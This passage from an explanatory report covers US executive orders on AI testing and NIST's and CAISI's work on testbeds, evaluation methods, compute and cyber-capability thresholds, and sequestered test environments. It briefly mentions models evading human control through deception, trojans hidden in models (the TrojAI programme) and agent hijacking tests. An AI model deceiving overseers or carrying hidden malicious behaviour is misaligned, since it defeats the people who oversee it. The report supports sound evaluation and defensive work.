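# Government test environments and consensus standards for AI safety: how executive orders call for them and how they are built

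## What the executive orders require and who carries them out

Since 2019, US presidents have used executive orders to direct federal agencies to develop ways to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to help industry agree on technical standards for them. Most of this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. NIST runs tests, publishes guidance and sends experts to the private organisations that negotiate standards. It does not regulate AI companies, and companies do not break the law by disregarding its AI guidance.

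The earliest of these orders, from February 2019, directed NIST to plan how the federal government would take part in writing AI standards, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. Testing became a central task in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government again examines the most capable models before release. Different agencies are now in charge, and the order addresses a narrower set of concerns.

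### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it as far as existing law allows, but companies and private citizens generally don't have to, because only Congress can make general law. Only Congress can appropriate money, so a president can order an agency to build a laboratory but cannot create the budget for it. Drafters usually state both limits in an order's closing clauses. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", and gives nobody a right to sue the government for failing to do so.

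Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Treasury, for example, had to form a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities but had not specifically requested money for one in the 2027 budget. An agency in that position has to take staff and computers from other work.

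A president can impose requirements on private companies when Congress has delegated that power by statute. In one part of his order, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence. He told the Commerce secretary to require companies developing very capable models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers set during training) and the results of certain safety tests.

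Trump's 2026 order has no such statute behind it. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences for AI models without invoking existing statutory authority or getting a new law from Congress, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt.

A president can also revise or repeal an executive order at any time, as the law firm Linklaters reminded its clients in 2026. Executive Order 14110, for example, lasted less than fifteen months.

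### Section 4.1 of Executive Order 14110

The instructions on testing and standards are in section 4.1 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register. Biden gave the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to carry them out, until 26 July 2024.

NIST first had to establish guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Industry might later develop this guidance into standards, but the order gave NIST no power to impose a standard itself. One companion document would extend NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, to generative AI. Another would add AI development practices to NIST's framework for writing secure software. NIST also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do. A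 benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. The order emphasized capabilities through which AI could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

NIST's second assignment was to write guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their own models, especially "dual-use foundation models". In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The order defined dual-use foundation models as large, general models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had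 added safeguards to block the dangerous uses, so recording a model's refusals is not enough to establish whether the definition applies. The guidelines did not cover AI components of national security systems.

NIST also had to help make available "testing environments, such as testbeds", working with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The order defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of technologies, including AI, to help people judge their "functionality, usability, and performance".

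The definition of a testbed covers both a building full of instruments and a "mechanism", which could be a software package or a standing test programme that outsiders can join. Tests must be "replicable", meaning that a second team repeating one should be able to get the same result. The definition does not mention safety. That purpose comes from section 4.1, where Biden asked for testbeds to support safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The same provision covered privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods of using data without exposing the people it describes.

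By the same deadline, the Energy Department had to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds and carry out the plan as far as the law and its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model could produce outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The department also had to develop guardrails against those outputs.

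Involving the Energy Department makes sense because its weapons laboratories employ the people who can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a nuclear weapon. The order also required testbeds that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, so that the equipment would still be useful for the next models.

### What NIST delivered and what Congress still requires

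In addition to the tasks in Section 4.1, NIST's list of its responsibilities under the order includes work on synthetic DNA providers, labelling and detecting AI-generated content, privacy protections and a plan for global engagement in AI standards.

NIST met much of this by the July 2024 deadline. It published the generative AI companion to its risk framework, the companion on secure software development and the global engagement plan. It also released Dioptra, free software for testing how well models withstand attacks. It published draft guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use models, which was still not final when Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department also set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive access to their major new models before and after public release, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

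The revocation ended the president's instruction to do this work but did not withdraw the finished documents. It also could not change NIST's statutory duties, which come mainly from two laws. The National AI Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, requires NIST to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, including ways to test for bias, and to develop a framework for managing risk. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 goes further on testing by directing NIST, in the agency's summary, to "establish testbeds to support the development of robust and trustworthy AI".

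The duty to build testbeds predates Biden's order and remains in force now that the order has ended. The order's 270-day deadline, focus on dual-use models and compulsory reporting by companies no longer apply. NIST has continued to build testbeds, and in July 2026 it opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

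### The change of course in 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It required three White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. If an action hindered the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. The order contains no instruction on testbeds or red-teaming, but it gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which again included testing.

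The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, and NIST (2026) counts itself in more than 25 of them. Several concern testing directly:

- NIST should support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, and publish guidelines with which federal agencies can evaluate AI systems themselves.
- The government should build and maintain evaluations related to national security, and keep them up to date.
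- NIST should study leading Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship.
- Agencies should meet at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations.

The plan also has the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation help fund testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings. It asks NIST to bring together companies, universities and public bodies in fields such as healthcare and energy to speed up the development and adoption of national standards.

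Some of this continues the earlier programme under another president, but some of it departs from that programme. The plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The evaluations of Chinese models have a purpose that Biden's order never mentioned. The plan also has less legal force, because a recommendation does not bind an agency as an order does.

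In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), changing its focus as well as its name. By March 2026 NIST was listing five focus areas for CAISI: the adoption of AI in the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Safety is not among them, although much of CAISI's testing is similar to the old institute's.

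On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change the same day, and NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next afternoon. A month later, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) spelled the testing unit's abbreviation with an extra S. The new name doesn't change anyone's duties. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI and exempts old rules, contracts and grants.

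### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Some accounts give the date as 21 May, but that date belongs to an earlier draft, which he had ready and withdrew that day, according to American Courant.

Much of the order concerns the defence of government computer networks. Section 3 deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, for two tasks. (The NSA is the military's signals intelligence agency. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian networks.)

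The agencies' first task was to create a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They had to use it to find the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Executive Order 14110's definition of a testbed required transparency, which a classified benchmark cannot offer to the public or to any developer the agencies choose not to tell. One argument for secrecy is that a published test of hacking ability would show attackers what to practise and let developers train their models for the test. But secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the benchmark measures what it should.

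The second task was to create a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under conditions that protect the company's secrets. It can also help choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

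Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Readers have disagreed about how much this settles. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the clause rules out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models before sale as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It also says a workable compulsory regime would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

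The text supports a narrower reading, in which the clause only stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licence. It does not remove any power an agency holds under another statute, and it does not bind Congress or the next president.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has also gone beyond requests and required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. By October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system. That is a judgement about the pressure on companies to take part, since they can legally decline without breaking the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that some dangerous models will go unexamined if major developers stay out or the government draws the criteria too narrowly.

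### Who does the work

NIST has a smaller role under Trump's order than it had under Biden's. Under section 4.1 of Biden's order, NIST led, in coordination with the Energy Department and others. Under section 3 of Trump's order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. Section 3 does not mention CAISI. The subject matter has also narrowed, from a long list of dangers that included biological weapons and loss of human control to cyber capabilities alone.

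CAISI still has a broad testing programme outside the order. In March 2026 NIST described the unit as a "central hub" for testing models across the government. It evaluates American and foreign models for general ability and for dangerous knowledge in cyber, chemical and biological fields. It also tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. CAISI chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, whose members include the Energy Department, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the defence department and the National Institutes of Health. This arrangement makes sense because CAISI has evaluation expertise and agreements with the developers, while the other agencies can recognise dangerous answers.

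Another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, runs open evaluation programmes for generative AI and prepares "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST offers to standards bodies.

CAISI's position has become less secure. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the unit still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is a serious problem for a measurement body, because other people can rely on its results only if they can see how it obtained them and trust that nobody improperly influenced them. Some of its partners still publish. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies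 judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, through its partnership with the unit.

### Guidelines, standards, commitments and regulations

These documents differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them, though news reports often call them all "rules" or "standards".

A guideline is advice that an agency publishes under its own name. A typical example is NIST's draft AI 800-2, which describes methods for making the results of automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, but it decides what goes into the final text. Evaluators do not have to follow the guideline.

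A voluntary consensus standard comes from a standards body, usually a private organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Interested parties negotiate the text in an open process that balances their interests and allows appeals. One example is ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard that defines basic AI terms. Government experts may take part but cannot dictate the outcome. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

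In a voluntary commitment, named companies make a promise about their own conduct. When Trump signed the "super intelligence" order in September 2026, technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) calls it a voluntary safety pact. Stanciuc lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Such a pact does not bind developers that did not sign, and a signatory that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and its standing with the White House.

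An agency issues a regulation under a power that Congress has granted, and anyone it covers must obey or face penalties. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce secretary to propose a regulation for American cloud computing providers. They would have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Biden cited the authority of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

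The categories can also combine. Biden's order required companies to tell the government how their models performed in any red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, but following the guidance itself remained voluntary.

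## Deciding what to test and where to set the threshold

Testing whether a model is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" requires first deciding what would count as a failure. Executive Order 14110 only partly settled this. In its principles, President Biden called for testing to help ensure that AI systems function as intended, resist misuse and dangerous modification, and comply with federal law. Those aims call for different tests. A tester gives a model ordinary work to learn whether it functions as intended, but has to attack it to learn whether it resists misuse.

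### From a phrase to a specification

A usable specification establishes, before anyone runs a test, which decision the result will inform, what the harm is and who could cause it, which capability or behaviour serves as a proxy for that harm, how that proxy will be measured, and what result triggers action.

The decision comes first because it changes what the tester should examine. A bank choosing a chatbot for its customers should test the product with its safeguards on, since customers will use it that way. An agency applying the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use model has to examine what the model can do without its safeguards.

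The order's examples of harm involve different sources of danger. For weapons of mass destruction, the order refers to "non-experts", so the test should measure how much the model helps someone without training. For evading human control, the danger comes from the model itself. For "powerful offensive cyber operations", the order doesn't specify an attacker, so the tester has to choose one. The choice matters because a small criminal group would gain far more from a capable model than an intelligence service that already employs specialists.

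Testers can't stage a real attack to see what happens, so they measure a substitute, which can differ greatly from the real thing. NIST points out that people make claims about a model's mathematical reasoning when the benchmark has measured only its accuracy at answering mathematics problems. Measurement scientists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a procedure measures the concept its users have in mind. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security is similarly weak evidence that a model can break into a network.

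Testers also choose between studying the model alone and studying people who use it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates capability evaluations, which cover what a system can do, from impact evaluations, which usually involve human subjects, treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, gives an example of a study with human subjects in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

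The difference between those rates is the model's "uplift", and whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how testers express it. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without a model and 25% succeed with it. The success rate has risen by 15 percentage points, to two and a half times its original level. If a second model raises the rate from 1% to 2.5%, the ratio is the same but the rise is only 1.5 points. Both models would cross a threshold set at doubling the success rate, but only the first would cross one set at a ten-point rise.

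Finally, someone has to decide which result triggers action, preferably before the test. Once the score is known, people with a launch date to meet have a strong incentive to argue that the threshold was too strict. Some developers already name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to the Forum.

### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

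NIST calls these activities TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). People often use the four words interchangeably, so a supplier may report that it has "validated" a product when it has checked much less than the buyer assumes. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a possible international standard, gives each word a separate meaning.

Suppose a town's water utility is buying an AI assistant that reads notices of newly discovered software flaws and tells two technicians which to fix first.

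Evaluation is the general term for determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. The utility evaluates the assistant when it compares the assistant with rival products, and the utility can use numbers, interviews or both.

Verification compares the product with its specification. If the contract requires the assistant to process each notice within a minute and to rank flaws by a published severity score, the supplier can verify both without visiting the waterworks.

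Validation tests whether the product meets the needs of its intended use, so it requires knowledge of the user and the setting. The assistant could pass verification and still fail validation if, for example, the technicians found that it ranked a flaw in a disconnected computer first and a flaw in the pump controller far down the list.

Testing is a method for reaching goals such as verification and validation. NIST defines a test as determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. For example, the utility could give the assistant 500 old notices and count how often its first choice matches that of a panel of engineers. The supplier might use the same kind of test for verification. A long conversation with the technicians about whether the assistant helps them is part of an evaluation, but it isn't a test.

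### Objectives that nobody can turn into a test

The utility may also want to keep its technicians from trusting the assistant too much. This goal is reasonable but hard to test, because trust varies with the person, the workload and the assistant's recent mistakes. Evaluators often cannot specify the relevant factors or hold them constant, which NIST lists among the limits of TEVV.

They can substitute something narrower. The utility could plant wrong rankings and count how often the technicians accept them. Another team could reproduce that count, but it leaves out much of what the utility meant by trust. Or they can keep the idea broad and survey the technicians about it, which costs more and brings in more subjective judgement. NIST describes this as a trade-off between reliability and validity, and no choice of method removes it.

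A narrower objective can also be the wrong one. NIST gives the example of an organisation that equates the security of a system with the security of its model. The utility's assistant might resist every manipulative prompt while the server it runs on has a default password.

Large systems are also hard to test because they have so many possible configurations. A system with only twenty on-off settings has 2²⁰, or just over a million, before anyone varies the inputs. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification in every case, but NIST considers such formal verification generally unachievable for large models, so evaluators have to rely on samples and probabilities. In addition, the developer, who understands the model, seldom sees how a distant customer will use it, and the customer doesn't understand the model.

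Some objectives are hard to test because people disagree about what they mean. NIST accepts that TEVV methods may never fully address heavily debated matters such as ethical behaviour. A test can measure how often a model gives a certain answer to a moral question, but the test's designers have to decide beforehand which answer is acceptable.

NIST's risk framework divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics, including safety, security and privacy. Each needs "its own portfolio of measurements and evaluations", according to NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)*. The agency has also designed an instrument, CoRIx, that keeps these characteristics separate. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* explains that its output is a tree in which each upper node summarises the more detailed results below it, with no single overall score. This is less misleading than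 an average of privacy and accuracy would be, but an official who needs a yes or a no must still decide which branches count.

### The TEVV-Athlon framework

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to build an assessment around their own objectives. It presents the method as suitable for anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. The method produces a "TEVV-Athlon", in which an organisation tests a system through a set of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

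In the first stage, "articulate and organize", the organisation states what it needs to know and arranges the evaluation around that. Our water utility might want its technicians to repair dangerous flaws sooner and to notice when the assistant is wrong.

In the second stage, "define and construct", the organisation decides what to measure and how. One Event could be a simulated working day on which the technicians handle fifty notices with the assistant's help. Another could be an automated run through the 500 old notices. The Tools could include software that records each decision and a questionnaire for the technicians. Time to repair could be one Block and error detection another, with both Events supplying data on error detection.

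The organisation then runs the assessment in the "apply and measure" stage and interprets the results in the last stage, "synthesize and interrogate". If the assistant did well on the old notices but the technicians did not make repairs any sooner, the utility has to work out why before deciding whether to buy.

The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Larry Marks, a risk consultant, approves of this in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026). He explains that NIST warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer that tunes a system for one benchmark may raise the score without making the system work better. NIST therefore recommends using several complementary methods and testing in real conditions. Marks expects auditors and executives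 to push to turn the framework into a checklist anyway, and suggests that managers always ask what an evaluation did not test.

This flexibility has a drawback that Marks does not discuss. If two utilities construct different TEVV-Athlons, their results don't show which assistant is better. The framework suits a buyer better than a regulator, because an agency that has to treat competing developers alike needs one fixed procedure and one threshold, which the framework does not provide.

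NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026 and asked, among other things, which kinds of evaluation it failed to cover. Industry had already commented on a similar question in September 2025, when NIST invited responses to its outline for a TEVV standard. The outline also proposes a general framework and leaves the choice of methods to the evaluator. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, welcomed this and contrasted it with "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised the process as a route to voluntary standards grounded in industry's expertise. Businesses naturally prefer a flexible standard if they might one day have to follow it.

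In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models, agreed that NIST should avoid prescribing methods in such a fast-moving field. But it objected that the outline treats TEVV as the whole of evaluation, and said that benchmarking and adversarial safety testing are separate traditions with their own purposes. It also asked for case studies, including some on detecting test material that has leaked into training data.

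The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) made the other request, for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose systems. NIST's definitions support this request, because validation requires a known use and a frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer hasn't imagined. A government laboratory can measure such a model's capabilities, but it can't validate the model for a water utility it doesn't know about. As of August 2026, NIST had still published only the outline of this standard.

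### Selecting models by training compute

Governments can't examine every model in depth, so they need a rule for choosing among them. The 2023 order used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies had to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Presumably the drafters thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology.

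A common approximation for the amount of compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) active for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text in training. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion pieces of text takes about 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold.

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at that speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations and under seventeen minutes to reach the biological threshold.

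Compute is useful as a threshold mainly because a developer can calculate it from the training plan. The government can therefore learn about a model before it exists, without needing access to it or a test that anyone could dispute. A model also can't hide its training compute by deliberately performing badly.

But the number of operations is a proxy for what a model can do. The 2023 order defined dual-use models by their capabilities. It used compute only to decide which models companies had to report, and only until the Commerce secretary set better technical conditions. The secretary was to update those conditions regularly, so the drafters evidently did not expect 10²⁶ operations to remain the right threshold.

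Had the interim rule of 2023 remained in force unchanged, its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would have missed most of the models that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site. The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

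The rule might still have caught the most powerful models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that Anthropic's largest models remain above the threshold. If he is right, the government would still learn about the first model with a new dangerous capability, but not about the cheaper ones that soon match it. That is a serious gap for harms that any competent criminal could cause with the second or third such model.

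One remedy is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ operations for models from large developers, and McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors'. The effect may not last long. Nesov estimates that new training methods in 2026 achieved about as much as tripling the compute would have. If that happened every year, developers would offset a tenfold cut in a little over two years. Each cut would also cover more models that used a lot of compute inefficiently and pose no threat.

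### Selecting models by measured capability

The 2026 order uses a model's performance on cyber benchmarks to decide whether it is covered, regardless of how much compute went into training it. Benchmark performance is a much more direct measure of potential harm than compute. Developers can't keep a model that is good at hacking under the threshold by training it with less compute, and a very large model that is bad at hacking isn't scrutinized unnecessarily.

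One disadvantage of this rule is that it requires a test. Testers need access to the model, which must be far enough along in training to show what it can do. The score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out an ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. If they give up early, a dangerous model can look harmless. The rule also covers only one subject, so under the 2026 order a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

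Tests can also become too easy as models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Once models complete nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which model is stronger. This is less of a problem for a threshold than for a ranking, because a model that solves every task has clearly passed the threshold. It becomes a problem again when officials want a second, higher threshold but have no tasks hard enough to define it.

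Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better training methods. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and can pick up much of their hacking ability.

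A sensible government would use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must come forward, then a capability test to decide which models need special handling. Biden's order partly did this by requiring companies above its compute threshold to report their red-team test results. McCandlish likewise argues that regulation should consider a model's actual abilities and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. A low threshold would mean some paperwork for developers of harmless models, but that seems a small burden compared with missing a dangerous one.

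### A specification for cyber capability

The government's actual threshold is classified, so the numbers in this example are invented. The decision is whether to designate a model as a covered frontier model under the 2026 order. Designation gives the government and its trusted partners early access to the model. It can also help with defence, since agencies should, according to the Federal Register text, help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. A false alarm may delay a release by some weeks, while a miss gives attackers the model before defenders have time to repair their systems. If officials consider a miss much worse, they should set the threshold low.

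The harm is a shutdown of a local utility by a criminal group with ordinary technical skills and $10,000 to spend. To succeed, the group would have to find a flaw in the utility's software, exploit it to get in, move through the network and reach the machines that run the plant. The test should measure whether a model can complete this whole sequence with little human help. Separate scores for each step would help to explain a failure, but they should not replace the overall result, because a model that can do each step in isolation may still fail to link them together.

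To measure the model's ability, testers give it isolated practice networks that it has not seen before, with defences typical of a small utility. They remove the model's safeguards, supply the tools that the group could obtain, and record the share of attempts in which the model reaches the plant's controls. A further trial, like the Forum's biological example, could compare people of ordinary skill working with and without the model.

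The threshold follows from the group's budget. If an attempt costs $500, the group can afford 20, and it needs only one to work. Officials decide that they will not accept more than an even chance of at least one success. If T is the highest chance they will accept, n the number of attempts and p the success rate of a single attempt, the highest acceptable rate is:

p = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n)

With T at 0.5 and n at 20, p is about 3.4%. Even a model that fails 19 times out of 20 is over this threshold, because it succeeds 5% of the time. If the group could make only five attempts, the threshold would rise to about 13%.

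The formula assumes that one failed attempt does not affect the next. This is doubtful when the attempts target a single utility, since a clumsy intrusion may set off an alarm and lead the staff to close the way in. The assumption is more realistic for a group that tries 20 different utilities and doesn't care which one it hits. Testers also need far more than a handful of runs, because a model with a true success rate of 3.4% would fail all of its first ten attempts about 70% of the time.

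The specification should also have an expiry date. NIST regards evaluation results as time-bound, and in this case the developer may train the model further, better tools may appear, and the price of an attempt may fall. If it fell to $100, the same group could afford 100 attempts, and the threshold would drop to about 0.7%. A model that was well below the threshold in the spring could then be over it by the autumn, even if the model hadn't changed.

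## Building the test environment

To run a test from a specification like the one for cyber capability, testers need practice networks, a way to connect a model to them, barriers that contain the model's activity, and a record of what the model does. The builder's choices affect what the results mean, and some choices that make a test more realistic also make it more dangerous.

### Public or sequestered data

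Public test data is the cheapest kind and the easiest to trust, because anyone can look for mistakes in it and repeat the test. But developers train their models on much of the internet, so the answers may already be in a model's training data. Test builders therefore sequester some data, meaning they keep it from model developers.

Sequestering also lets builders use material that its owner would never publish, such as medical records or police video. But outsiders can't check the questions. If an expert has mislabelled a tenth of the images, only the organisation that holds them can find out. The builder can publish the scoring method and a few sample questions, but people who use the results still have to trust whoever holds the rest.

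NIST had done this before chatbots became popular. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, research teams wrote software to detect malicious behaviour hidden in AI models during training. NIST scored the software on datasets withheld from the teams, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021).

### Where the model runs

A test requires the model and the questions to be on the same computer. If the developer gives the testers a copy of the model, they can run it on their own machines. They can then keep the questions in-house and repeat the test a year later on exactly the same model. But the developer has to trust the testers with its weights, which rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal, and they need hardware powerful enough to run the model.

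The testers can instead send their questions over an application programming interface (API), through which software exchanges requests and answers with a model on the developer's servers. This is much easier to arrange and doesn't require moving the weights. But the developer's computers receive every question, so a sequestered test stays secret only if the developer doesn't keep a copy. The testers also have to trust the developer about which version of the model is answering. They can write both points into their agreement with the developer. Neither problem arises with an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

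### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. NIST (2026) describes it as a "sequestered testbed environment" in which participation is voluntary.

The programme brings together data providers and model providers. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, they learn how well leading models do the task without having to run an evaluation themselves. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. The data is "blind", meaning the model developers have not seen it. NIST acts as a neutral host, which matters because a hospital may not want to hand its data to an AI company, and an AI company won't want a rival to grade its model.

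NIST (2026) plans to develop AITE in four phases. In the first, it accepts very few new tests and models and uses them to work out its procedures with outside partners. In the second, it adds a few more to widen the range of tasks and types of data. The third phase expands to a large number of tests and models, and the fourth allows open-ended growth. The phases have no dates because their timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations want to take part. The finished platform would run automatically and hold hundreds of tests.

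NIST tests the models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. This is fair to developers but ignores risk, so a model with an alarming new ability could wait behind a batch of minor updates. The first-come, first-served approach would be a poor fit for Executive Order 14409, under which the government may have only 30 days with a covered model before other partners receive it. NIST is more selective about datasets, which it chooses in the early phases by how easily it can add them and how much impact it expects them to have.

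According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, any model that conforms to the programme's API can enter. NIST promises to protect both models and data as controlled unclassified information, which is government information that isn't secret but that officials must still safeguard. However, the road map lists security good enough for operational data of this kind among its aims for the finished platform, so an agency with sensitive data should ask what protection exists now before sending any.

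Results go on a public leaderboard, which lists each model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and a measure of uncertainty. Without the uncertainty measure, readers couldn't tell whether a model's lead was due to chance. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the agency also names the organisation behind every submission. A company therefore can't hide a bad score after entering, but it can decline to enter, so the leaderboard may eventually represent only models whose developers expected them to do well.

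AITE started with three tests of image analysis and results from a single model, an open-source one from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives these scores for it:

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Metric | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Say how likely it is that an image shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
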